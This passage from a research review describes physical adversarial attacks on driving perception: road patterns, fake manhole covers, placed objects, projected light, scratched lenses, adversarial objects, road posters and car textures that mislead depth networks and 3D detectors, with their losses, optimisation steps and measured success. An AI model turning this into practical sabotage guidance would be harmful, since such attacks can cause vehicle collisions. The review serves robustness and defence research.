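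A textured car is also conspicuous. Zheng and colleagues limit the number of colours and say the seed looks more natural with the repetition module, but they report no test with human observers. Work on detectors suggests that making textures less conspicuous involves trade-offs. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that practical limits on a texture made it less effective against overhead detectors, though also changing the vehicle's shape recovered most of the lost effectiveness. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs to produce less conspicuous paint schemes, but does not model 3D shape or viewpoint.

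Covering a car's whole body also requires control of the vehicle for much longer than sticking on a patch, which a passer-by could do to a stranger's parked car. The most plausible attacker is therefore the car's owner or driver, who would also be in the car when the attack made the vehicle behind fail to brake.

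## Attacks through the surroundings, projected light and the lens

An attacker who can't repaint or touch a car may still be able to change the road around it, the light that falls on it or the camera that films it. Such attacks often alter pixels outside the object whose estimated depth they change, as do some of the digital attacks by Wong and colleagues.

### Patterns on the road

A depth network can take both perspective and elevation cues from the road. In *Beware of Road Markings* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues measured how strongly an object's estimated depth responds to each pixel in the image. In all eight networks they examined, the estimate responded strongly to the road near the object. Five of the networks are transformers, including the first version of Depth Anything.

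Their attack, AdvRM, therefore puts a pattern on the road between the camera and the obstacle and makes it look like a road marking. Each optimisation step works like this:

1. Warp the pattern to fit between the lane lines of a KITTI street scene.
2. Paste a random car, pedestrian or roadblock at the far end of the pattern.
3. Run the depth network and measure the estimated depth over the whole obstacle.
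4. Adjust the pattern to increase that depth, while keeping it similar to a real marking and leaving the estimated depth of the road beneath it unchanged.

The loss gives double weight to obstacle pixels whose depth has increased by less than the average, so the whole obstacle tends to move back together.

In the tests, the obstacle stood about 12 m away and the pattern covered the width of the lane for about 4.5 m. The estimated depth rose by an average of 151 per cent across the eight networks, which Liu, Wu and colleagues translate as a change from 12 m to 30 m. One network, DPT, raised the average considerably with an increase of 449 per cent. The median increase was about 102 per cent, and Depth Anything's was 50 per cent. The networks output relative depth, so these percentages apply to distances in metres only if the relative values have no unknown shift.

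A road pattern can affect obstacles that the attacker has never seen, but the effect varies by network. A pattern optimised with pedestrians raised Monodepth2's estimate for cars by 131 per cent, compared with 244 per cent for one optimised with cars. The pedestrian pattern raised GLPN's estimate for cars by only 6 per cent and did not raise it for roadblocks.

Liu, Wu and colleagues also compare their road pattern, AdvRM, with the car patch by Cheng and colleagues. For a single car, the road pattern raised the estimated depth by 187 per cent and the patch by 102 per cent. They attribute the gap to the patch mainly affecting the area it covers, but in their own test it shifted the estimated depth of 89 per cent of the car's pixels by at least 14 per cent. The road pattern has a clearer advantage with three pedestrians (a 242 per cent increase in estimated depth, against 14 per cent for the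 patch), because the patch affects only the obstacle it was made for.

The physical evidence is limited to a test with a printed road at a scale of about 1:50 and a 9 cm toy car. Monodepth2's depth estimate roughly doubled in this test, but the camera's distance varied by the equivalent of only 3 m.

A pattern on the road can also create a false obstacle. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, optimised a fake manhole cover to make the road surface appear very close to the camera. They used a patch-oriented loss to raise the estimated inverse depth on the cover and a second loss to make a segmentation network label the cover as something other than road. To place the cover correctly in each training image, they calculated every road pixel's position on the ground from the simulator's depth map.

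In images from the CARLA simulator, the cover changed Monodepth2's estimated distance by 43 per cent on average, while ordinary manhole covers changed it by 3 to 4 per cent. The attack affected an area of road more than twice the size of the cover, although the loss included only the cover itself. The segmentation network mislabelled 96 per cent of the cover's pixels.

These percentages apply only to short distances, because the optimisation placed the cover 1.8 to 2.6 m from the camera. A cover at 2.2 m that appears 43 per cent closer is misplaced by less than a metre. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 m in about 0.16 seconds, so the attack seems more relevant to slow robots and to cars about to pull away. The error also fell from 48 to 25 per cent as the cover moved farther from the camera.

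### Ordinary objects in misleading places

*π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) places ordinary objects such as ladders, barrier poles and clumps of grass beside the road, without any adversarial pattern. It optimises only the choice of object, its position and its angle. The attack exploits perspective. If a nearby object resembles a distant one in shape or texture, or lines up with it in the image, the network may treat the two as connected and give them similar depths.

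The attacker needs the network's depth maps but not its internals. The software first erases parts of the image, fills them in with plausible content and records how much the target's estimated depth changes. It keeps the areas that matter and where an object could plausibly stand, such as a pavement or lawn. It then renders the object there with realistic light and shadow, and a particle swarm search, in which many candidate positions share information about the best one so far, looks for the placement with the largest error:

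choose o, x, y, z, ρ to maximise E[ Σ |D(I) − D(I′)| ], summed over the target's pixels

Here o is the object, x, y and z give its position, ρ is its angle, I is the image without the object, and I′ is the image with it. E is the average over five video frames and five lighting conditions.

The absolute value means the attacker can't choose the direction of the error. In one example, a ladder made a distant tree appear almost as close as the ladder. In another, a traffic sign hid the foot of a tree, and the tree appeared farther away. That fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth relies on the edge where an object meets the ground.

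The mean depth error was 14.75 m in composited KITTI images and 10.14 m in 200 real scenes. In the composited images, the median error was 19.68 m for trees, 11.18 m for vehicles and 10.15 m for traffic signs. Distant targets can have larger errors in metres, since a car 10 m away can't appear more than 10 m closer but a tree 60 m away can. This may partly explain why the errors were largest for trees and buildings, which tend to be farther away.

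Flags and barrier poles caused median errors above 20 m, while roadblocks caused a median error of only 4.21 m, probably because a long, thin object can reach a distant target in the image. Large objects did not work better than small ones. The effect was steady when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but the median error could fall to 3 m at 40 m.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues then placed such objects in a driving simulator running Autoware, an open-source driving system. On roads without traffic, the car made improper lane changes in 63.4 per cent of cases, braked abruptly in 55.0 per cent and hit something in 23.9 per cent. With traffic, the collision rate was 42.4 per cent. None of this happened without the attack, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of careful placement from the effect of simply having a ladder by the road. The simulated car used the multi-camera detector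 BEVDet, so the crashes don't directly measure the harm from errors in Monodepth2.

**Generated objects.** Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, use a diffusion model to generate the object. Their method also starts by searching for influential areas, but uses the depth network's gradient to find the changes in each area that most affect the target. The diffusion model then paints an object matching a text description into the best area.

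A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, it calculates a direction s that makes the image more plausible. The attack adds a second direction that brings the target's depth closer to λ times its original value:

direction = s − γ · ∇L, with L = Σ (D(z) − λ · D(x))² over the target's pixels

Here x is the original image, z is the image with the object in it, and γ sets the strength of the attack. With λ = 1.5, the attack aims to make a car at 20 m appear at 30 m. Simply adding the two directions can produce artefacts, because the attack gradient may push towards images that are very unlikely under the diffusion model. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore first pass that gradient through the diffusion model's own derivatives, which turns it towards changes that are more likely under the model.

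The objects reportedly outperform earlier patches in digital tests and still work when printed. Unlike the ladders and poles of *π-Jack*, they require white-box access. The generator designs each object within a single picture, so a flat print will have the right perspective only from near that picture's viewpoint.

### Light on the target

A projector can change an object's appearance from a distance and leaves nothing behind, but it can only add light. It cannot put a dark pattern on a white van, and strong daylight reduces the contrast of the projection. Wen, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *DepthCloak* that a patch loses detail when projected onto a vehicle, so they simplified it to a grey pattern.

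A simulation of projected light has to account for reflections, room light and camera noise. Kusakabe and colleagues instead search for patterns by scoring real photographs, but they also ran the search with simulated scores for comparison. The simulated search found a pattern that made half of a locker vanish from the depth map in simulation, but not when they projected it onto the physical model.

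Their scene was a room at one twelfth of its real size, and the target depth map was that of the room without the object. They measured what remained of the object as a presence rate:

e = average of |d_attack − d_background| / |d_object − d_background|

The rate is 1 if the object is fully present and 0 if it has merged with the background. The attack reduced the rate to 0.312 for the small version of Depth Anything V2, and most of the locker appeared at the depth of the wall behind it. This is one of the few physical depth attacks tested on a model released since 2024, although the result is a single example.

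The search needed 1,700 rounds of 32 candidates, or about 54,000 photographs. Taking that many is feasible in a laboratory or perhaps a warehouse at night, but hardly with a car in traffic. Kusakabe and colleagues also acknowledge that the light is bright enough for people to see.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, combine light with a printed patch. For depth estimation, the patch is on the obstacle itself, so the attacker still needs access to its surface, and coloured light switches the effect on. Ideally, the patch p meets several conditions at once:

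D(x + p) ≈ D(x)

D(x + p + light 1) = farther

D(x + p + light 2) = nearer

This is possible because coloured light changes the contrast between parts of a print. Red light brightens the red areas and leaves the blue ones dark, so the camera records a different pattern. The optimisation sums one loss for each lighting condition and one for the condition without the trigger. Each added goal leaves less freedom to meet the others, and Jiang and colleagues show that an effective pattern becomes harder to find.

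They describe a second kind of trigger for traffic signs, a nearby object such as a traffic cone that activates the patch. A permanent patch affects every vulnerable vehicle whose camera captures it and may soon attract attention. A switchable patch lets the attacker wait for a particular vehicle, but someone has to operate the light or place the cone at the right time.

### Damage to the camera

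An attacker with access to the camera does not need to change the scene. According to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a 2024 attack called LensAttack used an extra optical element in front of the camera to cause depth errors of 2.7 m in physical tests. This can work because both distance formulas given earlier contain the focal length. If an added lens magnifies the image by 10 per cent and the network still relies on the old focal length, familiar size and height in the image both make a car at 20 m appear at about 18 m. Because both cues give the same wrong distance, comparing them would not reveal the error.

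*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* studies a less conspicuous change: one or more small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. A scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight strikes it. The scratch then scatters the light into a streak across the image, which can blur an object's outline or the point where it meets the road.

The attacker can't place the streak freely. If the scratch projects to a line through image point q with direction ŝ, and the light appears at point r, the centre of the streak lies at the point on the line nearest to the light:

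c = q + [(r − q) · ŝ] ŝ

If the line is vertical at column 800 and a headlight appears at column 820, row 450, the streak is centred at column 800, row 450. The streak moves up and down the line with the headlight and fades as the headlight moves sideways away from the line. Each scratch is defined by an angle and an offset, so the standard attack, which uses two scratches, has four numbers to optimise. The search needs the depth estimates but no gradients.

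The digital tests used 892 frames from nuScenes, 385 of them taken at night. Night was the main setting because headlights are strong and consistent triggers that move with the target vehicle. By day, the attack relies on reflections from bodywork and glass. The table gives the change in estimated distance at night as a percentage of the true distance. The first three networks estimate depth and the other three are monocular 3D detectors:

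| Network | Random scratches | Optimised for "closer" | Optimised for "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −7.81 | −29.12 | +8.52 |
| md4all | −3.30 | −32.43 | +23.00 |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.20 | −8.84 | +35.90 |
| FCOS3D | +1.28 | −1.65 | +6.46 |
| PGD | +0.78 | −1.93 | +6.15 |
| OVM3D | −0.41 | −7.52 | +8.51 |

The attack affected the detectors much less than the depth networks, perhaps because the detectors have learned typical sizes for each class of object. By day, they missed 6 to 8 per cent of the vehicles they had found without the attack, compared with less than 1 per cent at night. Among the depth networks, md4all had the largest "closer" error, although its developers designed it for darkness and bad weather. Training for bad weather helped RobustDepth resist a whole-car texture, but it evidently doesn't help against every kind of attack.

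The attacker has to make the scratch before the target comes into view. On scenes and vehicles not used in the optimisation, the scratches kept 24 to 92 per cent of their effect on the depth networks if the target appeared at a similar distance and angle.

In the physical tests, the researchers filmed a car with two cameras, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean one. The distortion was strongest when the approaching car was 15 to 30 m away. In the strongest case, which was by day, md4all's distance estimate rose from about 20 m to 26 m. With the car's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed md4all's estimate by only 0.1 per cent on average, which is good evidence that the light causes the error. When the headlights pointed almost straight at the camera, the detector OVM3D missed the car in every frame filmed through the scratched cover and in 6.1 per cent of frames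 filmed through the clean one.

A second camera did not prevent the attack. A scratched cover over one side of a commercial stereo camera made part of a surface 21 m away appear to be about 2 m away.

The attack fails if many lights create their own streaks. The researchers haven't tested it on cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have their front camera. The streak's length depends strongly on the distance between the scratch and the lens, so these results apply to cameras with an exposed lens or a cover directly in front of it.

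### One place or one vehicle

A road pattern stays in one place and can affect many vehicles, while a scratch stays with one vehicle and can affect it in many places. This difference shapes the attacker's other constraints:

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | When it works | What people can see | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road marking or manhole cover | The road | Whenever a vehicle approaches | An apparently normal road feature | Passing vehicles with a vulnerable network |
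| Roadside object | The roadside | While the object stays in position | A familiar object | Passing vehicles with a suitable view |
| Projected light | A clear line to the target | While the projector is on | A bright pattern | Vehicles facing the target at that time |
| Switchable patch | The target's surface, then a light | When the light is on | A permanent patch | Vehicles the attacker chooses |
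| Added lens | The victim's camera | All the time | An extra part on the camera | One vehicle |
| Scratched lens or cover | The victim's camera, once | When a bright light lines up | Apparent wear | One vehicle |

In a place-based attack, anyone who uses the road could discover the attacker, and a road crew can end the attack for all vehicles at once. To find a scratch on a lens, someone has to inspect the right camera, and the errors it causes may be hard to reproduce in a workshop because they depend on the position of another car's headlights.

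A road pattern also endangers fewer vehicles than drive past it. When Liu, Wu and colleagues tested AdvRM patterns on networks the patterns had not been optimised for, the estimated depth changed by less than 7 per cent, even with three methods meant to improve transfer. The placements in *π-Jack* transferred better, causing 2 to 3 m less error on average than on the original network, but only between Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth, which are closely related. An attacker who scratches a particular car's camera at least knows which car it is, and can try to find out which network it runs.

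## Attacks on camera-based 3D object detectors

Many 3D detectors produce boxes without a separate depth network, so an attack has to target the detector itself. An attacker can target any part of the detector's output, or the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features from which the detector computes that output.

### What an attacker can change

For each object, a detector outputs a class, a confidence score and a box of seven numbers:

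B = (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ)

The first three numbers give the centre, the next three give the length, width and height, and θ gives the heading. Many detectors also predict a velocity.

Software discards boxes with low confidence, so an attack that lowers the score makes an object disappear, and one that raises the score at an empty spot invents an object. An attack on the class can turn a car into a pedestrian, which the planning software expects to move quite differently. An attack on position, size or heading leaves the object in the output but gives it the wrong place or shape. Xie and colleagues attack the class by maximising the ordinary training loss for classification. Their position attack instead maximises this sum, averaged over the objects:

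L = |position error| + |heading error| + |velocity error|

Whether a wrong box counts as a detection depends on the measure. Average precision on nuScenes compares only the centres of the boxes, so a box with the right centre counts even if its heading is 90 degrees off. Other tests use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the total space they cover. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the box with the wrong heading has an IoU of 0.25. A box with the right heading falls below an IoU of 0.5 if it is more than 1.5 m off along the car's length or 0.6 m off to the side. A test can therefore count a car as missed because of an attack when the detector still reports it slightly out of place.

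An attack can also target the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features that the detector uses to predict boxes. Several tasks often share one BEV grid, so corrupting it can affect all of them.

### How a depth error moves a box

A pixel fixes the direction r of a viewing ray. With r scaled so that its forward part equals 1, a depth of d puts the surface at the point

P = d · r

relative to the camera. All three coordinates are proportional to d, so a depth estimate that is 25 per cent too large makes every coordinate 25 per cent too large. If the centre of a car is 20 m ahead, 5 m to the right and 0.9 m below the camera, the error moves it to 25 m ahead, 6.25 m to the right and 1.1 m below. The box has moved about 5.2 m, beyond every distance limit in the nuScenes score. It has also drifted more than a metre sideways, although the attack changed only the depth. Pseudo-LiDAR points shift in the same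 way after a depth attack.

The same percentage error in depth causes a larger position error for distant objects. A 10 per cent error shifts the predicted position of a car at 8 m by 0.8 m, which fails only the strictest nuScenes distance threshold. At 35 m the shift is 3.5 m, which fails all but the loosest.

BEVDet uses its depth estimates to place image features on the grid. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a BEVDet model with grid cells 0.6 m wide, so a depth error of 5.2 m would put a car's features about nine cells from their correct position. DETR3D and BEVFormer have no depth map to corrupt, but they must still infer distance from learned cues because all points on one viewing ray land on the same pixel. An attack can therefore cause errors in the inferred distance.

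### Which designs proved weaker

Two studies from 2023 compared detector designs under attack. The models they tested date from 2021 and 2022, so the results are mainly useful for what they suggest about the designs.

Xie and colleagues used a small subset of nuScenes and white-box attacks. Their pixel attacks could change each value by up to 5 brightness steps. Their patch attacks put a pattern at the centre of each object, scaled to the object's size in the image. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS), averaged over several attack strengths, for six detectors with the same type of image network:

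| Detector | No attack | Pixels, class | Pixels, position | Patch, class | Patch, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.395 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| PGD-Det | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.162 |
| BEVDet | 0.386 | 0.112 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| BEVDepth | 0.417 | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.130 | 0.175 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.203 |
| BEVFormer, single frame | 0.413 | 0.156 | 0.139 | 0.178 | 0.191 |

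Every detector lost more than half its score under every attack. FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which predict boxes from one image at a time, scored lowest when the pixel attack targeted position, while BEVDet scored lowest when the attack targeted class.

Better depth estimates made detection more robust to attack. BEVDepth adds distances measured by LiDAR to BEVDet's training, and Xie and colleagues report that this improved the score under attack by 39.6 per cent in versions with a smaller image network. For the versions in the table, the overall average is 21 per cent higher.

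DETR3D did best in all four columns, sometimes by a small margin. Xie and colleagues suggest that detectors without a depth map can be more robust because the attack has no depth estimate to corrupt. PETR has no depth map either, yet both versions scored lower than DETR3D under the patch attacks, so leaving out the depth map is evidently not enough.

They also optimised one universal patch per detector and tried it on the others. BEVFormer's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.282 with a random patch. The patch made for FCOS3D reduced it to 0.221, while BEVFormer's own patch only reduced it to 0.266. BEVDet's patch had little effect even on BEVDet. A patch may therefore fail on other detectors simply because the optimisation never found a strong one.

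A real patch looks different from each camera, but its pattern stays the same as the car drives past. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) account for both facts. They fix the patch's four corners to a place on the object in 3D, project the corners into each camera and warp the pattern to fit. The gradient passes back through the warp to a single pattern.

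In one test they attacked only objects that two neighbouring cameras both see, with new patches for every frame. In the other, each object kept its patches for a whole driving scene. The table gives mAP, with patch sizes as a share of the object:

| Detector | Two cameras, no patch | Two cameras, 5% | Whole scene, no patch | Whole scene, 5% | Whole scene, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.213 | 0.129 | 0.298 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
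| BEVDet | 0.194 | 0.033 | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| BEVDepth | 0.235 | 0.044 | 0.332 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| DETR3D | 0.273 | 0.035 | 0.347 | 0.163 | 0.095 |
| BEVFormer | 0.290 | 0.041 | 0.370 | 0.188 | 0.117 |

Detectors that combine cameras remained vulnerable even when an object appeared in two camera views. FCOS3D, which processes each image separately, was the most robust in those cases. Over whole scenes, BEVFormer was the most robust, while BEVDet lost 87 per cent of its mAP under attack with the smaller patch.

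Zhu and colleagues conclude that BEV detectors are more vulnerable to adversarial patterns, and attribute this to redundant features. The BEV grid covers the whole area around the car, most of it empty, which leaves room for false objects. To test this explanation, they compared BEVFormer with DETR3D, which uses the same image network. A pixel attack changed the image features of both detectors by nearly the same amount, so any difference had to arise later. In BEVFormer's grid, the attack produced strong responses in empty areas, which led to false boxes. However, this observation comes from a single visualised example, and the two detectors had almost the same mAP under this attack, at 0.018 for DETR3D and 0.016 for BEVFormer.

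Xie and colleagues, however, found BEV detectors more robust to attacks on position. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify detectors and which losses they attack. Xie and colleagues count DETR3D, the most robust camera design in one study, as a BEV detector, but Zhu and colleagues don't, so its results support opposite conclusions. Zhu and colleagues also maximise the whole training loss, which increases with false boxes and wrong classes as well as wrong positions. Both studies find BEVDet fragile and BEVDepth somewhat more robust. These two detectors received smaller images than the others, but they were still less robust than FCOS3D when Zhu and colleagues retrained them at twice the resolution.

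The studies also differ on whether memory of earlier frames protects a detector. Xie and colleagues found that it helped when only the current frame was attacked. When they attacked every frame, memory made the larger BEVFormer slightly worse but still helped the smaller one. Zhu and colleagues found that memory helped both BEVFormer and BEVDet against scene-long patches. Xie and colleagues could compute a new pattern for each frame, while a scene-long patch has to work in all of them. A printed pattern does too, so the result from Zhu and colleagues is the better guide to physical attacks.

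### An object beside the car

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, leave the target vehicle untouched and stand an object next to it. The object starts as a grey cylinder 2 m tall. Each optimisation step works like this:

1. Place the object beside a corner of a vehicle's annotated 3D box.
2. Render it into all the camera images, using each camera's known position.
3. Erase the parts that nearer objects would hide.
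4. Run the detector and adjust the object's colours, and slightly its shape, to lower the loss.

Step 3 first finds objects that overlap the cylinder in the image. It then checks in a top-down view whether they are in the wedge between the camera and the cylinder. Without this check, the attacker would optimise for views in which the cylinder shows through parked cars.

The loss has three terms:

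L = L_conf + α · L_pos + β · L_sim

L_conf is the detector's confidence at the vehicles' true positions. L_pos is the negative of the box error, so lowering it moves the boxes away. L_sim measures how similar the BEV features are with and without the object, and lowering it disturbs the rest of the scene.

Li and colleagues compare the finished object with the plain grey cylinder in the same place, which separates the attack from the effect of blocking the view. The middle columns give mAP. The last column gives the fall in the number of detected vehicles, at an IoU threshold of 0.3, after the adversarial object replaces the grey one:

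| Detector | No object | Grey cylinder | Adversarial object | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45.4% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 43.8% |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 24.5% |

These tests used 15 objects at a time, each beside a vehicle. When Li and colleagues put a single, fully visible object at a random place 7 to 27 m from the camera car, BEVDet lost only 17.5 per cent of vehicles. With ten objects it lost 79.3 per cent. Vehicles near the camera car, which matter most for braking, were the hardest to hide, with BEVDet losing 37 per cent of those within 20 m and 93 per cent of those 40 to 60 m away.

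In the ablations, changing only the object's shape reduced BEVDet's mAP from 0.263 to 0.252, while changing only its colours reduced it to 0.136. The attack's effect therefore comes mostly from the colours on the cylinder. Adding the term for the BEV features, which Li and colleagues present as a main component, lowered mAP only from 0.131 to 0.130.

Some of the optimised textures resemble pedestrians or traffic cones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors rely too heavily on which objects usually appear together. They may be right, but the textures could also be disturbing the features of nearby objects. The object was almost as effective 3 m from the vehicle as it was at 0.5 m, which fits either explanation.

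The attack also works on newer detectors such as GeoBEV, a 2025 model that learns depth from LiDAR in training but uses only cameras when running. It made GeoBEV lose 44.7 per cent of vehicles. The object kept part of its effect on a BEVDet model that Li and colleagues had trained on attacked images to make it more robust. For a physical test, they photographed a printed version beside a parked car, moving one camera through six positions. In the example images the car's box shifts or a second car appears, but they report no success rate. AdvMTO, by Cui and colleagues, uses adversarial objects against BEV detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR.

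### A stretch of road that reads as a car

AdvRoad, an attack by Wang and colleagues, uses a poster laid flat on the road to make a camera-based 3D object detector report a vehicle that isn't there. The poster looks like tarmac, unlike the garish one used in an earlier attack of the same kind.

The attack works in two stages. The first trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into poster images, against a second network that tries to distinguish those images from more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road. The generator is also trained to fool the detector. Each training image has its real objects masked out and a false vehicle label added at the poster's position, so the detector's training loss measures how close the attack is to success. Averaging this loss over many scenes and positions produces posters that work from a range of views. The second stage freezes the generator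 and searches its random inputs for the poster that works best in one scene.

An attempt succeeds if the detector reports an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The posters lay 7 to 10 m from the car. These are the success rates in nuScenes images for the three detectors with a ResNet50 image network:

| Detector | Nothing added | Flat photo of a real car | AdvRoad | Earlier poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
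| BEVDet | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |

Against BEVDet4D, AdvRoad is only slightly more effective than laying a photograph of a car on the ground. The photograph was not optimised to fool the detector, so BEVDet4D evidently detects cars by their appearance, even without the right geometry. BEVFormer was much harder to fool this way, although the photograph fooled a version with a different image network in 20.9 per cent of cases.

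The 62.6 per cent on BEVDet includes the scene-specific search. A poster taken straight from the generator reached 23.4 per cent, which is probably closer to what an attacker could expect from a poster not tailored to a particular place. The tests also accept boxes with confidence as low as 0.1, and software with a higher threshold would discard some of them.

The physical tests used one printed poster and a detector that Wang and colleagues had trained for their own camera and surroundings. The detector reported a false object in 49.4 per cent of frames in sunlight, 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. Lighting mattered more than wrinkles or partial covering, because a pattern this close to the colour of the road depends on small differences in colour. Posters made for one family of detectors worked poorly on another. Some made for BEVFormer fooled a BEVDet model in only 2.4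 per cent of cases.

### BEVCA erases the car from the grid

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026) presents BEVCA, a texture that covers the whole car. The paper has the most direct comparison so far between a patch and whole-object textures on 3D detectors.

The attack needs pictures of the same painted car from all six cameras at once. The simulator gives each camera's position on the observing vehicle, and a change of coordinates gives its position relative to the target:

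camera relative to target = T · camera relative to observer

T holds the relative position and heading of the two vehicles. A differentiable renderer then draws the car for every camera with the same texture, and a second network adds the scene's light and shadow.

BEVCA doesn't try to lower the detector's confidence directly. It tries to make the BEV features look as if the car weren't there:

1. Simulate each scene twice, once with the painted car and once without any car, and compute the BEV features B_adv and B_no.
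2. Subtract them and take absolute values: B_diff = |B_adv − B_no|.
3. Keep only the part of the grid around the car's true position. In terms of distance r and angle θ from the observer, the mask keeps cells with |r − r_car| ≤ 15 m and |θ − θ_car| ≤ 15°.
4. Average the remaining non-zero differences, and change the texture to make that average smaller.

The last term of the loss is a smoothness penalty. If the average reached zero, the later stages of the network, whatever their task, would receive the features of an empty road at that spot.

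Without the mask, the texture hardly worked, because differences in the rest of the grid drowned out the signal from the car. A car covers some 8 m² of the grid, a square roughly 102 m wide. That is less than 0.1 per cent, well below the share of about 3 per cent given in the paper for the target. The mask does cover about 3 per cent when the car is 20 m away. It is 30 m long in the viewing direction and, at that distance, about 10 m wide. That shape would suit features that spread along the viewing ray because the network is unsure of the depth.

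The table gives average precision for the target car in simulated scenes. BEVCA was optimised on the base version of BEVFormer, and the other four columns are the black-box tests for detection. CNCA is a whole-car texture made to fool ordinary 2D detectors:

| Pattern on the car | Base | Small | Tiny | Base, with segmentation | Small, with segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.618 | 0.721 | 0.514 | 0.750 | 0.634 |
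| Patch | 0.601 | 0.702 | 0.516 | 0.703 | 0.608 |
| Whole-car texture optimised on detection scores | 0.564 | 0.683 | 0.498 | 0.728 | 0.597 |
| CNCA | 0.567 | 0.626 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.523 |
| BEVCA | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 0.331 |

Compared with the best earlier pattern for each model, BEVCA lowered average precision by a further 36.2 per cent on average across the four black-box detectors. The gain was 54 per cent on the small model and 6 per cent on the tiny one. On three networks that label the area covered by vehicles in the top-down view, the gain averaged 21.6 per cent.

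### How far the comparison with patches holds

The patch had about as little effect as normal paint. The paper attributes this to the patch's small size, but the texture in the third row of the table covers the whole car and does little better than the patch, and worse on one detector. Full coverage alone therefore gained almost nothing in this test, and most of BEVCA's advantage comes from attacking the masked BEV features. The fair comparison would be a patch optimised with the same loss as BEVCA, but no one has reported one.

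The paper also put the earlier patch and five rival textures on the simulated car as their developers had released them, without optimising them again. The rival textures were designed to attack 2D detectors, while BEVCA was developed with full access to a detector closely related to those in the test.

The same patch method did far better against BEVDet. When Li and colleagues put the patch on the nearest vehicle in each view, the detector lost between 41 and 76 per cent of vehicles, depending on the IoU threshold. In the scene-long test by Zhu and colleagues, patches covering 5 per cent of each object cut BEVFormer's mAP by about half, and patches covering 10 per cent cut it by two thirds. Their attacker had an easier task, with patches on the surfaces of every object and a separate optimisation for each scene, but the results still show that small patches can hurt a BEV detector.

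Fine-tuning is a less serious worry. The detectors had been trained on real photographs and did poorly in the simulator, so the researchers briefly trained each one on 500 simulated samples before the test, which could have made the models unusually sensitive to simulated textures. But the paper also reports results for the original models, and BEVCA's average gain over the best rival is again about 36 per cent. The original models detected the normally painted car much less reliably, with an average precision of 0.309 on the base version, compared with 0.618 after fine-tuning.

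The four black-box detectors in the simulation are all versions of BEVFormer, the network BEVCA was optimised on, and differ in size or in an added task. They therefore give limited evidence that the attack transfers to other designs. The segmentation networks have different designs and give better evidence, although the gain on them is smaller.

The base model's average precision also varied erratically with direction and distance, ranging from 0.001 to 0.641 across 24 combinations of only 40 samples each. The highest value was at least as high as the model's overall score for normal paint.

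**The full-size car.** The physical test is stronger than most in this field. The researchers covered a real Audi with the printed texture and photographed it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They took 150 samples each with normal paint, CNCA and BEVCA, from various distances and directions. The success rate is the share of cars detected in normal paint that the detector no longer found, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

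| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet, class-balanced training | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The paper's 51.18 per cent figure for black-box attacks is the average of the last three rows. Two of those rows are BEVDet models, so the texture did transfer to a substantially different design here.

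The 64.4 per cent rate on BEVDet is higher than the rate on the model under direct attack, probably more because of BEVDet than because of the texture. CNCA, which was not designed to attack any 3D detector, also scored highest on BEVDet. CNCA averaged 35.8 per cent over the same three rows, about 15 percentage points below BEVCA. The test included no patch on the real car and no random wrap to measure how many cars a detector misses merely because the paint is unfamiliar.

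## Attacks on LiDAR and on sensor fusion

Paint hardly affects the distances a LiDAR measures, but it can change how well a surface reflects infrared light, and so the strength of each return, which most sensors also record. Research on physical attacks mostly leaves return strength out, so the attacker can change only an object's shape. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) attacks detector versions that ignore it, and *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets it to zero for every point.

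### How a gradient reaches the shape

To optimise a shape, the attacker simulates the sensor by ray casting. The software sends a virtual ray in each direction in which the real laser would fire, and finds the first triangle of the object's mesh that the ray hits. With the sensor at the origin, a ray direction r of length 1, a triangle corner v and a direction n perpendicular to the triangle, the distance to the hit is

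t = (n · v) / (n · r)

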